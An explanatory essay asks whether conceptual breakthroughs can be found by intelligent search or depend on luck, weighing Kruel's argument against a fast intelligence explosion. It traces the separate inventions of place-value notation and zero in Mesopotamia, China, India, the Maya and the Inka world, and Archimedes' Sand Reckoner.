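# Can conceptual revolutions be found by search, or do they depend on luck? Place-value notation and the limits of faster discovery

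## What is the claim that conceptual revolutions depend on luck?

Place-value notation, or positional notation, is a way of writing numbers in which a digit's value depends on its position. In 227, the first 2 means two hundreds and the second means two tens. Most of the world now writes numbers this way. The idea looks obvious to people who learned it in their first years at school, but Archimedes, one of the best mathematicians of the ancient world, did all his work without it.

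That contrast has made the notation a test case in a dispute about discovery. Some people who doubt that a very intelligent machine would quickly transform knowledge argue that nothing guides a searcher to the greatest insights. If the next such insight could turn up anywhere, a clever searcher knows no better than a dull one where to look, and extra intelligence shortens the wait only a little. Their critics reply that able people, and greater numbers of them, have already made discovery visibly faster. The dispute began with artificial intelligence, but much of the evidence comes from the history of mathematics, the theory of search and the record of human science.

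### Two ways to write 227 and 205

Additive notation sums the values of the signs and makes little or no use of position. In Roman numerals, a familiar example, 227 is CCXXVII: two hundreds, two tens, a five and two ones. (Position matters slightly, since IV is four and VI is six.) The number 205 has no tens, so the writer leaves out the sign for ten and writes CCV, which is unambiguous.

A writer who uses place value cannot leave out an empty position. If nothing marks the missing tens in 205, the number reads as 25. A gap between the digits helps only as long as every copyist keeps it, and a gap at the end of a number, as in 250, is invisible. A placeholder zero solves this problem by marking the empty position. Treating zero as a number that can be added or multiplied is a separate step.

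In return the writer gets a great deal. Ten signs suffice for whole numbers of any size, where an additive system needs a new sign for each larger unit. To multiply 227 by ten, one writes a 0 after it; to do the same to CCXXVII, one replaces every sign and gets MMCCLXX. The rules of calculation also repeat from column to column. Matuschak, in *Inventing the Hindu-Arabic numerals requires both design genius and mathematical genius*, gives the sum 22 + 33, in which the single fact that 2 and 3 make 5 does duty twice, and regards this self-similarity as critical to the system's power.

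A conceptual revolution is a discovery that changes the terms in which problems are stated, and doesn't just solve a problem already stated. Mathematicians trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem had a stated problem, which was to show that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. The proof took more than 350 years to find and runs to over a hundred pages, but all that time anyone could say what a proof would have to establish, and results for particular values of n gave mathematicians some sense of progress. A Roman tax clerk could complain that his sums took too long, but he could not have asked for place value with a placeholder zero, because he would have needed to have the idea already.

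### Kruel's argument

Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, made the case for luck on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and the risks of AI. He was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which AI improves AI and capability rises very fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's best-known writer, thought this rise was likely to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and expected it to bring technology that people would need decades to develop. Kruel, who said he lacked the education to evaluate current AI research, thought such forecasts rested on the unexamined assumption that more intelligence makes the next discovery come sooner.

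Kruel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011) opens with Donald Rumsfeld's 2002 remark about unknown unknowns, the things nobody knows or knows to look for. Kruel compares intelligence to a searchlight for finding them. A brighter light reaches farther, but the unknown unknowns may also lie farther and farther apart. An intelligence explosion would require the light's reach to grow much faster than the gaps, and Kruel sees no reason to expect that.

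In a comment thread, Kruel doubted that a Babylonian mathematician whose thinking was sped up a million times would discover place-value notation in a few days. He also doubted that the mathematician would soon come up with quantum physics, even after digesting all the knowledge of his time. In another comment, Kruel imagined uploading the mathematician to a supercomputer and called it highly speculative that the mathematician could get to modern science by brute force.

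The doubt is bolder than it sounds, since three days at a million times normal speed amount to about 8,000 years of thinking. The Babylonian is a poor example because scribes in Babylonia already used place-value notation, in base 60. A Roman would be a better one, or Archimedes himself. Quantum physics and place-value notation also test different things. Quantum physics rests on laboratory measurements, and Kruel himself asked how many insights depend on experiments that nobody can speed up. Place-value notation needs only a writing surface and something to count, so if an accelerated Archimedes missed it, slow experiments could not explain why.

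Kruel's explanation was that conceptual revolutions are not signposted, meaning that they leave no detectable clues a searcher could use to tell when it is getting closer. He thought they lie "scattered randomly across design space", the set of all possible candidates, and become rarer with each step of improvement. No heuristic, or rule of thumb about what to try first, picks them out. He allowed that a searcher can find small improvements by trying an altered design, watching the result and adjusting. Large ones lie over a "conceptual horizon", where the searcher can't estimate where they are or how long it would take to stumble on them.

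Kruel claimed that, without clues to follow, an intelligent searcher and natural selection both "rely on dumb luck when it comes to genuine novelty". But in his essay he grants intelligence five advantages over evolution: it has goals, it thinks ahead, it can jump fitness gaps (reach a good design without passing through a series of designs that each beat the last), it can experiment directly, and it can take over solutions that other agents have found. He had named only the first three in an earlier thread, where a critic supplied the other two and implied that such advantages were too important to set aside.

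Kruel's historical evidence is weaker than his argument. He wrote that Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had made the time ripe, but many other physicists were born at about the same time. Kruel also cited Benoît Mandelbrot, whose research on fractals had no foreseeable use and now underlies computer-generated landscapes in films. This example shows that nobody could predict the idea's uses, but not that a search couldn't have found the idea.

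Kruel also proposed an explanation of where novelty comes from. People pursue many unpromising projects at the same time (his usual example was research into rare diseases of cute kittens), and a few of them produce useful results that nobody planned. He suggested that the noisiness of the human brain helps because it distracts people from the path that looks best on the evidence, whereas a single-minded machine would lack such distractions.

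### The premises

One can reconstruct the argument as five premises.

1. History: the greatest advances in knowledge came from conceptual revolutions, and chance had a large part in those.
2. Search: conceptual revolutions are not signposted, so no heuristic leads to them.
3. Search: they lie farther apart the more the searcher already knows.
4. Intelligence: intelligence speeds up discovery by exploiting clues, and so is mainly useful for well-defined problems and for adapting what is already known.
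5. Intelligence: a dramatic gain in intelligence itself requires a conceptual revolution.

If the claims about search are right, and intelligence works by exploiting clues, then greater intelligence helps little in finding the next conceptual revolution. The fifth premise extends this conclusion to AI that improves AI, and the conclusion about discovery doesn't depend on it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that there are no signposts, which is hard to establish from the historical record. Centuries can pass without a discovery because everybody overlooked the clues or because there were none, so the long absence of place value from Greek mathematics does not by itself tell us which kind of idea it was. A participant in one of the threads remarked that a competent engineer sent back to ancient Greece could build amazing devices with the technology of the time. This is also consistent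 with either view. If useful ideas were within reach for centuries and nobody found them, perhaps luck is indispensable, or perhaps a better searcher would have found many of them.

Kruel also moved between a strong conclusion and a much weaker one. His remark about dumb luck suggests that intelligence hardly helps at all with real novelty. Elsewhere he was more careful, conceding that some insights would obviously arrive sooner if the whole Babylonian world were accelerated. He asked how much sooner, and whether the benefit would be proportional to the resources. The searchlight metaphor fits the weaker conclusion that intelligence helps, but less than proportionally.

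The weak reading is much easier to believe, and much less of an obstacle to fast discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of discovery grows only as the square root of the searcher's power. A searcher a million times as powerful would then make a discovery in one year instead of a thousand. "Less than proportional" describes this case, but also one where the wait barely changes, so we can conclude little from the weak reading until someone estimates how much speed increases with power.

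The same example can also support a different explanation. Matuschak, writing about design rather than AI, imagines a tax collector in ancient Rome who hires a design studio to rethink his accounts. The designers interview everyone involved, question the brief and sketch ideas with the royal mathematicians. They make improvements but do not arrive at Hindu-Arabic numerals, which Matuschak thinks would have taken years, possibly generations, of work by someone expert in both mathematics and design. This is consistent with Kruel's view that a sensible procedure would have failed, but Matuschak thinks the designers lacked a rare ability. If ability was the main constraint, a more able searcher should have found the numerals much sooner.

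### The first replies

Readers objected to Kruel's essay in the thread below it. One could not accept that innovation is random noise, because new technology has grown so fast, but agreed that some foundational steps, such as the acceptance of the scientific method, looked like luck. Another observed, without giving figures, that innovations are more frequent where there are more scientists, and where those scientists have higher IQs, more time for research and closer contact with one another. The effect of numbers proves little against Kruel, since more tickets mean more wins even in a lottery, but the effect of ability is a real problem for him, because clever people do no better in a lottery than anyone else. A third reader saw diminishing returns, since universities now hold far more scientists than in the nineteenth century but don't keep producing ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's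 equations.

Somebody recalled a suggestion that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could search the whole of design space and so wouldn't need luck. A reader responded that this misunderstands intelligence. Patience is enough to reach the ten-billionth digit of pi by working through the whole calculation, but an intelligent person would work out how to get it in about a minute on a desktop computer. The reader also complained that speaking of "dumb luck" treats discovery as a black box. The example only partly answers Kruel, because finding a digit of pi is a stated problem, and he had granted that intelligence is good at those. Still, the better method isn't part of the problem statement, so a solver looking for a shortcut can end up with a new idea that nobody had asked for.

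In another thread, a critic of Kruel's restriction of intelligence to well-defined problems asked whether the discovery of general relativity was a well-defined problem. The same critic added that there are no creative chimps. If novelty were only luck, chimpanzees should have produced some. Kruel treated the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a single case and probably an outlier. He also said that a chimp's brain sped up a million times would not quickly reach human-level intelligence. That is plausible, but it weakens the strong reading because it implies that the quality of a mind greatly affects what it can find.

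The critic also saw evolution's blindness as an advantage, because it lets evolution find things that a rational agent would never find, hidden where no such agent would think to look. The reply was that "never" is a very strong word, because an intelligent agent can use evolution itself through genetic algorithms, programs that vary candidate solutions and select among them. When it runs out of clues, it can search blindly on a computer instead of waiting for generations of animals. The critic conceded that if intelligence needed as long as evolution does, there would be no intelligence explosion.

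The most systematic reply ran in six steps, with a degree of confidence attached to each:

| Step | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Over the last hundred years humans have built technology to achieve certain goals | almost 1 |
| Some of it far outdoes its nearest biological counterpart, as in moving freight | almost 1 |
| Evolution would have needed millennia to produce anything equally capable | over 0.99 |
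| Human intelligence is primarily responsible for that technology | about 0.9 |
| Technology could in principle do what intelligence does when it develops technology | over 0.99 |
| Such machines would develop technology significantly better than humans do | over 0.95 |

Multiplied together, the figures give about 0.84, and the critic claimed a confidence of 0.8 or more that humans could in principle build such systems. Kruel rejected the comparison with evolution because evolution never selected for moving freight. He thought like should be compared with like, and aircraft are still less energy-efficient and manoeuvrable than birds and insects. (Readers of the essay had objected to his flight examples because small bodies are stronger for their size than large ones, whether evolved or engineered.) He also held that science advances largely by an evolutionary process, and he refused to put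 probabilities on informal arguments. A better answer, which he did not press, is that the six steps show intelligence outpacing evolution at moving freight farther and faster, a goal that engineers can state and measure.

Another participant doubted the fourth step because technology involves a great deal of tinkering. If everybody thought twice as quickly, he or she argued, technology would not develop twice as quickly, because building and testing limit the pace. The participant who proposed the six steps partly agreed, saying that if intelligence means only reaching the same conclusions faster, it has almost nothing to do with technological development. Kruel gave the Babylonian more speed but no new abilities, so even if he failed, that would be little evidence about a mind that thinks better.

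Kruel asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from nothing but the rules. A reader pointed to AIXI-MC, a practical approximation of a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which had learned to play Pac-Man, and suggested that two copies might gradually teach each other chess. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which did learn chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and within hours outplayed Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. But chess gives a search about as clear feedback as it can get, because every game ends in a result and a rising share of wins shows that the search is on the right track. Someone could also have scored ways of writing numbers, by timing clerks as they worked through the same sums, but only after realizing that the notation could be changed.

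## How was place-value notation invented, and how many times?

The first people known to have written numbers by position were clerks in southern Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, around the 21st century BCE. Nobody knows which of them had the idea. People in China, India, Central America and the Andes later wrote or laid out numbers by position too. Estimates of how many of these were separate inventions depend on how readily one assumes that ideas spread between peoples. The number matters because luck alone is a poor explanation for an idea that several peoples reached on their own.

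### Bookkeeping in Mesopotamia

Before they had writing, accountants in Mesopotamia kept track of goods with small clay tokens. Høyrup (2011), in *Written Mathematical Traditions in Ancient Mesopotamia*, dates the first writing to about 3200 BCE, in the city of Uruk, and holds that its inventors made it only for accounting. Uruk's officials used different sets of numerals for different things. One set had signs for 1, 10, 60, 600, 3,600 and 36,000, and was used to count many kinds of discrete objects. Another, which included a sign for 120, was used for rations of bread and grain, and there were others for volumes of grain and areas of land. The same sign could have different values in different sets.

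From about 2900 BCE onward, officials gave up most of the special-purpose sets and used the one with steps of 10 and 6 for nearly everything, according to *The Comparative History of Numerical Notation* (Chrisomalis, 2003), a survey of more than 100 systems. This notation was additive, so a scribe wrote 205 with three signs for 60, two for 10 and five for 1.

A change of tools then made the notation look more positional than it was. Scribes had pressed the sign for 60 into the clay with a thicker stylus, which made it a larger version of the sign for 1. Once they wrote all their numerals with a single wedge-shaped stylus, the difference in size shrank until the two signs were identical, and readers had to tell them apart by position. The notation still had separate signs for 600 and 3,600, so it did not yet use place value, but Chrisomalis allows that the identical signs may have helped somebody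 think of the idea.

Høyrup (2012), in *A hypothetical history of Old Babylonian mathematics*, links place-value notation to an economic and administrative reform soon after 2075 BCE in the state historians call Ur III. The reformers organised much of the workforce into labour troops under overseer scribes, who had to account for output against fixed norms, such as the number of standard bricks made in a day or the amount of earth carried a certain distance. Checking these accounts created a need for the notation, because it took an enormous number of multiplications and divisions in units that were awkward to convert.

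The scribes solved this problem with a set of tables built around a new way of writing numbers. A scribe first used a conversion table to turn each measurement into a base-60 number of standard units. *Theories on the Origins of the Sexagesimal System*, a student essay by Wang that draws on the historian Eleanor Robson, gives the example of adding a third of a mina, one shekel and a quarter of a shekel of silver. A mina was 60 shekels, so the total is 21¼ shekels, which the scribe could write in base 60 as 21 15, since a quarter is fifteen sixtieths.

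The scribe multiplied using multiplication tables. To divide, he looked up the reciprocal of the divisor and multiplied by that. *Old Babylonian supra-utilitarian mathematics* (Høyrup, 2024) illustrates this with 30 divided by 4. The table of reciprocals gives 15 for 4, because a quarter is fifteen sixtieths. Thirty times 15 is 450, or seven sixties and thirty, which the scribe wrote as 7 30 and understood as 7½. He then converted the answer back into everyday measures and entered it in the account in the older, unambiguous numerals. Outside school, scribes used place value only for such intermediate steps.

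Høyrup thinks the idea of place value may be older than the reform but became worth using only as part of the whole set of tables. A scribe who thought of it a century earlier, without the tables, would have gained little. The notation and the tables were useful only together, so this was a fitness gap of the kind that Kruel granted intelligence can jump. Ur III administrators seem to have jumped it within about a generation once they had a reason to.

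The date took a long time to establish, because scribes discarded their rough work and a tablet containing only numbers is hard to date by its handwriting. Robson first noticed that schools in the Old Babylonian period (2000 to 1600 BCE) still taught some technical constants that had gone out of use after Ur III. She later found tables of reciprocals in dated contexts, and Høyrup considers the date settled. Chrisomalis also accepted some evidence for the 21st century BCE, but was unconvinced by an argument for a date two or three centuries earlier.

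### Two thousand years with hardly any zero

Babylonian scribes wrote every digit from 1 to 59 with two marks, a vertical wedge for 1 and a corner-shaped wedge for 10. Historians transcribe the digits with spaces between them. In this transcription, 2 3 45 is 2 × 3,600 + 3 × 60 + 45, or 7,425, and 205 is written 3 25.

But 3 25 is not always 205. The scribes had no equivalent of a decimal point to show where the whole number ended, and in the early centuries no sign for an empty position either, so the same wedges had many possible readings:

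| Reading of 3 25 | Value |
|---|---|
| 3 × 60 + 25 | 205 |
| 3 × 3,600 + 25 × 60 | 12,300 |
| 3 × 3,600 + 0 × 60 + 25 | 10,825 |
| 3 + 25/60 | 3 5⁄12 |

Some scribes left a wide space for an empty position in the middle of a number. Others did not, and some wide spaces on the tablets mean nothing. Context made this less of a problem than it sounds. Høyrup compares the notation to a slide rule, the calculating device engineers used before pocket calculators, which also gives the digits of an answer but not its size. An engineer knew from the job whether he needed 3.5 or 350 cubic metres of concrete, and an overseer would have known whether he had 3 workers or 205.

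Høyrup points out that a few texts from the city of Susa, from late in the Old Babylonian period, contain a placeholder zero, though it often marks missing tens or ones inside a digit rather than a missing power of 60. Histories of mathematics, however, usually date the first placeholder to the Seleucid period, roughly 300 BCE or later. The placeholder therefore appeared about four centuries after Ur III if the Susa texts count, and nearly eighteen centuries after if they don't.

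Scribes had earlier used the Seleucid sign to separate sentences. Chrisomalis, following the historian Otto Neugebauer, describes tablets where it stands between two digits even though there is no empty position between them. A scribe who wrote 20 7, meaning 1,207, put the sign in the middle so that nobody would read the wedges together as 27. Chrisomalis warns against building a theory of the origin of zero on this, but it does show that scribes used the sign to prevent a particular misreading. They seldom put it at the end of a number and never treated it as a number itself, and Chrisomalis knows of no Babylonian text in which it stands alone.

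Place value nearly disappeared. Chrisomalis thinks scholars stopped using it around 1600 BCE and revived it more than a thousand years later. Høyrup finds traces of it in between. In the seventh century BCE, for example, the Assyrian king Assurbanipal boasted that he could find reciprocals and do difficult multiplications. It is unclear whether his scholars had inherited a practice still in use or were reviving an old one.

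### Rods, day counts and knotted cords

By the last centuries BCE, officials and mathematicians in China were calculating with short rods laid out in columns for ones, tens, hundreds and so on. They used one to five rods for the digits 1 to 5, and in the digits 6 to 9 a rod laid crosswise counted as five. They placed the rods upright for ones, flat for tens and upright again for hundreds, to keep neighbouring columns distinct.

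An empty column needed no sign. Turning the rods in alternate columns also helped readers notice a missing column, which had been a problem for Babylonian readers. In 25 the two rods lie flat and the five stand upright, but in 205 both groups stand upright, so a reader can see that a column is missing even if the gap has closed up. (This doesn't work for 2005, where the two rods lie flat again.) According to the teaching site Lumen Learning, the counting board was probably the origin of China's base-10 system. A written zero came much later. An astronomer of Indian descent working in China described Indian numerals, with a dot for zero, between 713 and 741 CE, but the oldest surviving Chinese mathematical text with a circle for zero dates from 1247.

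The Maya and their neighbours used position to count days. In the Long Count, a calendar that numbers days from a fixed starting point, the places are worth 1, 20, 360, 7,200 and 144,000. The oldest known Long Count date, from 36 BCE, is 7.16.3.2.13:

7 × 144,000 + 16 × 7,200 + 3 × 360 + 2 × 20 + 13 = 1,124,333 days

Each Maya place value is 20 times the one before it, except the third, 360, which is 18 times the second. This makes the third place close to the number of days in a year, which is useful in a calendar but awkward in arithmetic, because moving a digit one place to the left does not always multiply its value by the same amount. Bailey and Borwein (2011) argue in *The Greatest Mathematical Discovery?* that this irregularity kept Maya numerals from becoming efficient for computation.

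Bailey and Borwein also write that the Maya had a zero before 36 BCE, but the date from that year has no empty place. Zeros appear in Long Count inscriptions only later, by the fourth century CE. Some researchers suspect that Mesoamerican scribes began with a positional count that had no zero and used digits from 1 to 20 instead of 0 to 19. Base ten can also work without a zero if it has a single sign for ten. With T for ten, 205 becomes 1T5, meaning one hundred, ten tens and five. If the Long Count started this way, then place value does not require a zero, and people who already had place value would have had less reason to look for one.

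The Inka, who ruled much of the Andes in the 15th and early 16th centuries CE, recorded census figures and tribute on knotted cords. Each cord carries clusters of knots, with the ones nearest the free end and the tens, hundreds and thousands above them. A cord for 205 has two knots in the hundreds place, a bare stretch where the tens would be, and a knot for five in the ones place. The cord-makers used a long knot with several turns for most digits in the ones place, so a reader could tell 25 from 250 by whether the cord ended in a long knot, without needing a symbol for zero.

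### India and the dispute over dates

Indian scribes of the third century BCE already had a single sign for each number from 1 to 9, in what historians call the Brahmi numerals. They also had separate signs for 10, 20, 30 and so on, and for the hundreds and thousands, so they wrote 205 as the sign for 200 followed by the sign for 5. Turning this into our system means keeping the first nine signs, dropping the others and adding a zero. Chrisomalis calls the change "a very simple one", yet it came some eight or nine centuries after the first Brahmi numerals.

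Several inscriptions from Orissa, in eastern India, seem to date from partway through the change. Between 635 and 690 CE, scribes there wrote numbers such as 137 as 100 3 7, using the old sign for a hundred but putting the tens and ones in positional form. The historians Datta and Singh took these for late work by writers who were forgetting the old notation. Chrisomalis thinks it far more likely that the writers were trying out the new notation and had not fully grasped it. The dates support his view, because the first fully positional date found in India is from 693, just after these inscriptions.

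Scribes at Mari, on the Euphrates, had tried something similar some 2,400 years earlier. Their ordinary decimal notation had a sign for "hundred", which they sometimes left out, so that 476 became 4 70 6. Hammurabi's conquest of the city in the 18th century BCE ended the practice. In both places writers moved towards place value by dropping a sign readers didn't need, which looks much more like a small improvement than a leap beyond Kruel's conceptual horizon.

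The earliest secure inscription with a positional zero comes from Sambor in Cambodia. Written in Old Khmer and Sanskrit, it gives the year as 605 of the Śaka era (683 CE), with a dot for the zero. An Old Malay inscription from Palembang, on Sumatra, gives the same year with a small circle for the zero. Chrisomalis trusts the Sambor text because it concerns the calendar. Many of the early Indian candidates are copper plates recording land grants, a kind of document that people forged to support their claims. The most famous, the Sankheda plate, bears a date equivalent to 595 CE, but specialists remain wary of it. Chrisomalis puts the invention 50 to 100 years before the Cambodian inscription, in a place he cannot identify.

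Written works suggest an earlier date. Bailey and Borwein favour the *Lokavibhaga*, an Indian work on the structure of the universe, which contains numbers as large as 70,500,000,000,000,000 and enough astronomical detail to date it to 25 August 458 CE. However, *The Hindu-Arabic Numeral System*, a set of course notes from East Tennessee State University, points out that the surviving text is a considerably later translation. The text also writes its numbers in words, one for each digit, rather than numerals. In *The Bakhshālī Manuscript*, Plofker, Keller and colleagues (2017) cite earlier Indian texts, from the first centuries CE, that describe decimal place value using counting rods or tokens set out in places for units, tens, hundreds and thousands. They think place-value notation was probably in use centuries before 550 CE.

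Chrisomalis dismisses any claim for positional numerals before the mid-sixth century. This disagreement is partly about what counts as positional notation. He is dating written digits, and many additive inscriptions survive from the period when positional ones are supposedly missing. But tokens on a board and digits spoken as words leave no inscriptions, so Indians quite possibly calculated by position for several hundred years before anyone carved a number that way.

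The Bakhshali manuscript shows how easily a document can be misdated. A farm labourer found its 70 birch-bark leaves near Peshawar in 1881, and they contain worked arithmetic problems that use a dot for zero. In 2017 the University of Oxford announced in *Carbon dating finds Bakhshali manuscript contains oldest recorded origins of the symbol* that the manuscript was centuries older than scholars had thought. Radiocarbon tests had dated one leaf to 224 to 383 CE, but another to 680 to 779 and a third to 885 to 993.

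Plofker and colleagues objected that the first two leaves appear to be by one scribe, and that a problem about mixing gold alloys begins on one and continues on the other. This would be implausible if one leaf was written in the fourth century and the other in the eighth. They argued that even if the leaves did differ in age, the writing could be no older than the youngest leaf. Oxford tested the manuscript again and published the results in 2024 in *Radiocarbon dating of the Bakhshālī manuscript*, by Chivall, Lladó-Buisán and colleagues. According to the encyclopedia article *Bakhshali manuscript*, the new tests date the leaf that had seemed oldest to between 931 and 1032 CE, and the whole manuscript to between 799 and 1102. The manuscript therefore no longer supports an early date for the zero, although it may be a copy of something older.

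What sets the Indian zero apart is that people calculated with it. Plofker and colleagues give as the earliest definite evidence an astronomical work of about 550 CE, which defines a quantity as "sixty minus zero". In 628 the mathematician Brahmagupta set out rules. Zero is what remains when one subtracts a number from itself, adding it changes nothing, and multiplying by it gives zero. (He also thought that zero divided by zero is zero, which mathematicians no longer accept.)

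Written calculation could lead fairly directly from using zero as a placeholder to treating it as a number. One problem in the Bakhshali manuscript requires multiplying 108,625 by 59,425. Anyone working this out digit by digit in writing would, within minutes, have had to multiply something by the 0 in 108,625 and known what to write down. The question hardly comes up on a counting board, because there is nothing in the column to multiply.

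Chrisomalis thinks the zero may have a literary or religious origin rather than an arithmetical one. He notes that nearly all the early positional numerals record dates, and that Indian authors had long written dates in a cryptic style that used words for digits, including a word for "void". The tokens that Plofker and colleagues describe suggest a more practical origin, and the surviving evidence is not enough to decide between the two.

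### The three components

Bailey and Borwein divide the modern system into three ideas: signs that do not depict the quantity they stand for, the use of position to determine a sign's value, and a zero that is both a placeholder and a number. They argue that some civilisations found one or two of these, but that only India combined all three with good methods of calculation.

The list comes from Georges Ifrah's *The Universal History of Numbers*, a popular book with a poor reputation among specialists. The historian Dauben opened his review with a French verdict, "historically unacceptable, a deception". The blog De Programmatica Ipsum quotes another historian, James Ritter, who found so many errors in the French edition that a lay reader could not tell what was true from what was merely possible or false. The list of components is still usable because it analyzes our own numerals, but one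 should check each entry in the table below against other historians.

| System | Abstract signs | Position | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylonian | No, repeated wedges | Yes, base 60 | Placeholder, late and irregular |
| Greek astronomers' fractions | Yes, letters | Yes, base 60, for fractions only | Placeholder, perhaps more |
| Chinese rods | No, repeated rods | Yes, base 10 | Empty column; written circle by 1247 |
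| Maya Long Count | No, bars and dots | Yes, with one irregular step | Placeholder; its role in arithmetic is uncertain |
| Inka cords | No, counted knots | Yes, base 10 | Bare stretch of cord |
| Brahmi numerals | Yes, above 3 | No | None |
| Later Indian numerals | Yes | Yes, base 10 | A number by about 550 CE |

The Greek case fits Bailey and Borwein's account least well. Around the second century BCE, Greek astronomers borrowed base-60 fractions from Babylonia and wrote the digits with letters of their alphabet. Plofker and colleagues classify the Greek zero as a placeholder, but Chrisomalis credits the Greeks with a more abstract idea of zero than the Babylonians had. On his view, the Greeks had something close to all three components, though they kept writing whole numbers additively.

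Abstract signs also seem less important than the other two. Scribes in Babylonia solved what we would call quadratic equations using repeated wedges, and people in China calculated very well with repeated rods. Signs like ours save space and strokes, but most of the gain in calculation comes from position, so it is most useful to count the inventions of position.

### How many inventions?

In *Histories of Numbers*, Chemla (2021) observes that world histories of numerals, including Ifrah's, all give each civilisation its own chapter. This layout can mislead readers into assuming that each civilisation had only one system and invented it independently. Mesopotamian scribes used several systems side by side, and ideas can spread between civilisations.

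If the idea could have travelled between two systems, a cautious count treats them as one invention, while a generous count treats them as two unless there is evidence that it did. The two counts differ most in Asia. Chrisomalis rejects the view of some older scholars that the Babylonian zero spread east to India, because Babylonian numerals used repeated signs in base 60, Indian numerals use single signs in base 10, and the last known positional cuneiform text dates from the first century CE. This is good evidence that nobody copied the numerals, but weaker evidence that nobody passed on the idea alone, since Greek astronomy influenced Indian astronomy and Greek astronomers had base-60 fractions. Lumen Learning mentions the possibility that India took place value from China. Chinese counting rods are old enough, but the transmission that historians can document, of the dot for zero, went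 from India to China.

The American systems are easier to identify as independent inventions. One scholar proposed that the Maya zero had come from India across the Pacific, which Chrisomalis calls "quite preposterous". The Maya carved counts of days on stone in base 20, while the Inka recorded numbers on knotted cords in base 10. Because the two peoples also lived far apart, their systems would be counted as one invention only on a very cautious count.

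| What to count | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2: one in the Old World, one in the Americas | 5: Mesopotamia, China, India, Maya, Inka |
| A sign for an empty place | 2: one in the Old World, Maya | 3: Babylonia, India, Maya |
| Zero as a number | 1: India | 3: India, Greece, Maya |
| Abstract signs, position and a working zero for whole numbers | 1: India | 1: India |

Four is probably the safest count of independent inventions of place-value notation, with India as a possible fifth. A lower count would require a link between Chinese counting rods and Babylonian tablets, and there is no good evidence of one.

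If place-value notation had been invented only twice, that would pose little problem for Kruel's argument. One invention in each hemisphere over several thousand years is roughly what we would expect from a rare accident. Four or five inventions are harder to explain by luck, particularly if the inventors had something in common that led them to the idea.

Three of the inventions arose in large states, where Mesopotamian, Chinese and Inka officials had a great many things to count. The Maya fit this pattern less well, because the Long Count was a calendar, and India fits only if the tokens came before the cryptic dates. Administrative need was not enough by itself, since Egypt had a large bureaucracy for three thousand years and never wrote its numbers by position. The MIT Press Reader's *Re-counting the Cognitive History of Numerals*, an interview with Chrisomalis, reports more than 100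 ways of writing numbers over 5,500 years, so the inventors of place value were a small minority. Many of the rest had no reason to look for it, because they used numerals to record results and did their arithmetic by other means.

People often calculated on a board with columns, which already has place value. A pebble in the second column is worth ten in the first, and an empty column shows that there is nothing in that place. Drawing what is on the board gives something close to a positional numeral. People calculating in China, and perhaps in India, had this strong clue. Such a clue makes an invention more likely, but not quick. The Greeks and Romans had it too, and they used counting boards for centuries while still writing their whole numbers additively.

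The best evidence for Kruel's view is the time between the invention of one component and the next. Mesopotamian scribes had written numerals for about 1,100 years before they had place value. The first definite evidence of zero as a number comes from another country, some 2,600 years after place value. If place value had made zero an obvious next step, someone in Babylonia should have taken it.

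India is a partial counterexample. By Chrisomalis's dating, positional numerals and a written zero appeared there together, and Brahmagupta's rules followed within about a century. Indian scribes wrote each digit with a single sign in base 10, where empty places are common. Empty places are much rarer in base 60. Only 59 of the numbers from 1 to 3,599 have an empty final place, whereas nearly a fifth of three-digit numbers in base 10 contain a zero. A Babylonian scribe met empty places less often, and when he did, he usually knew from the task what the answer had to be.

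The long delays, such as the centuries without a zero, are also weak evidence of how long an invention would have taken someone who was looking for it. Høyrup says ordinary Ur III scribes were trained by drilling routines, and that even modest independent thought was apparently unwelcome. They learned their tables by heart and used them. Very few people in Mesopotamia can have spent any time wondering whether there was a better way to write numbers.

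## Why did able mathematicians do without place value for so long?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827) supplied the best historical evidence for the luck view, although he meant to praise the mathematicians of India. In the English version that the Mathematical Association of America reproduces, Laplace calls place value so simple that people overlook its merit, and adds that "it escaped the genius of Archimedes and Apollonius". Archimedes died in 212 BCE, and Apollonius, a younger contemporary, wrote the great ancient treatise on conic sections. If ability led people to such ideas, Archimedes or Apollonius should have thought of place value.

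Things other than a lack of ability or luck could have kept these mathematicians from place value, so the inference fails. They may have had little need for it, and the gain may have been smaller than it looks now. Later Greeks had the idea but used it for only one purpose. A notation is also of limited use if nobody else can read it. Archimedes is a good test of these explanations because he designed a number system.

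### The Sand Reckoner

In the *Sand Reckoner*, Archimedes set out to name a number larger than the number of sand grains that would fill the universe. The largest Greek number word was the myriad, 10,000. A Greek could speak of a myriad myriads, which is 100 million, but had no regular way to name larger numbers.

Archimedes called the numbers up to 100 million the first order. He made 100 million the unit of the second order, which runs up to 100 million times 100 million, or 10¹⁶. That number is the unit of the third order, and so on. He called the first 100 million orders the first period, and used its last number as the unit of a second period. He carried the scheme to a number that we would write as a 1 followed by 80 quadrillion zeros.

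Counting the sand took only a small part of this system. His estimate was 10⁶³ grains, or ten million units of the eighth order, whose unit is 10⁵⁶. He also stated a rule for multiplying such numbers, which in modern notation is bˣ × bʸ = bˣ⁺ʸ.

Each order is worth 100 million times the one before, so Archimedes had something like place value in base 100 million, but he spelled out the name of each place in words. To make the system positional, he needed to write the counts in a row and drop the names. Manca (2023), in *The Archimedean Origin of Modern Positional Number Systems*, reconstructs a short route to such a notation. He shrinks the first order from 100 million numbers to ten, and gives a digit a small circle for each level of the cycle it has completed. Ten is then 1°, thirteen is 1°3, a hundred is 1°° and 136 is 1°°3°6. The circles in 1°°3°6 are redundant because each digit's place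 already shows how many it should have, so the number can be written as 136. But without circles, 1°°6° (160) and 1°°6 (106) both become 16 because nothing marks the empty place, and Manca sees in this a natural motive for zero.

Much of this route is Manca's own. Archimedes described his system in words, without symbols. On Manca's reading, the original scheme also skips most numbers, since it names only powers of 100 million and their multiples, so Manca has to reinterpret it as a way of counting 1, 2, 3. Cutting the first order to ten is an even bigger change, because the Greeks already had a good way of writing small numbers and Archimedes had no reason to replace it. The reconstruction shows that the two systems are logically close, but it is much weaker evidence that someone in Archimedes' position would have noticed.

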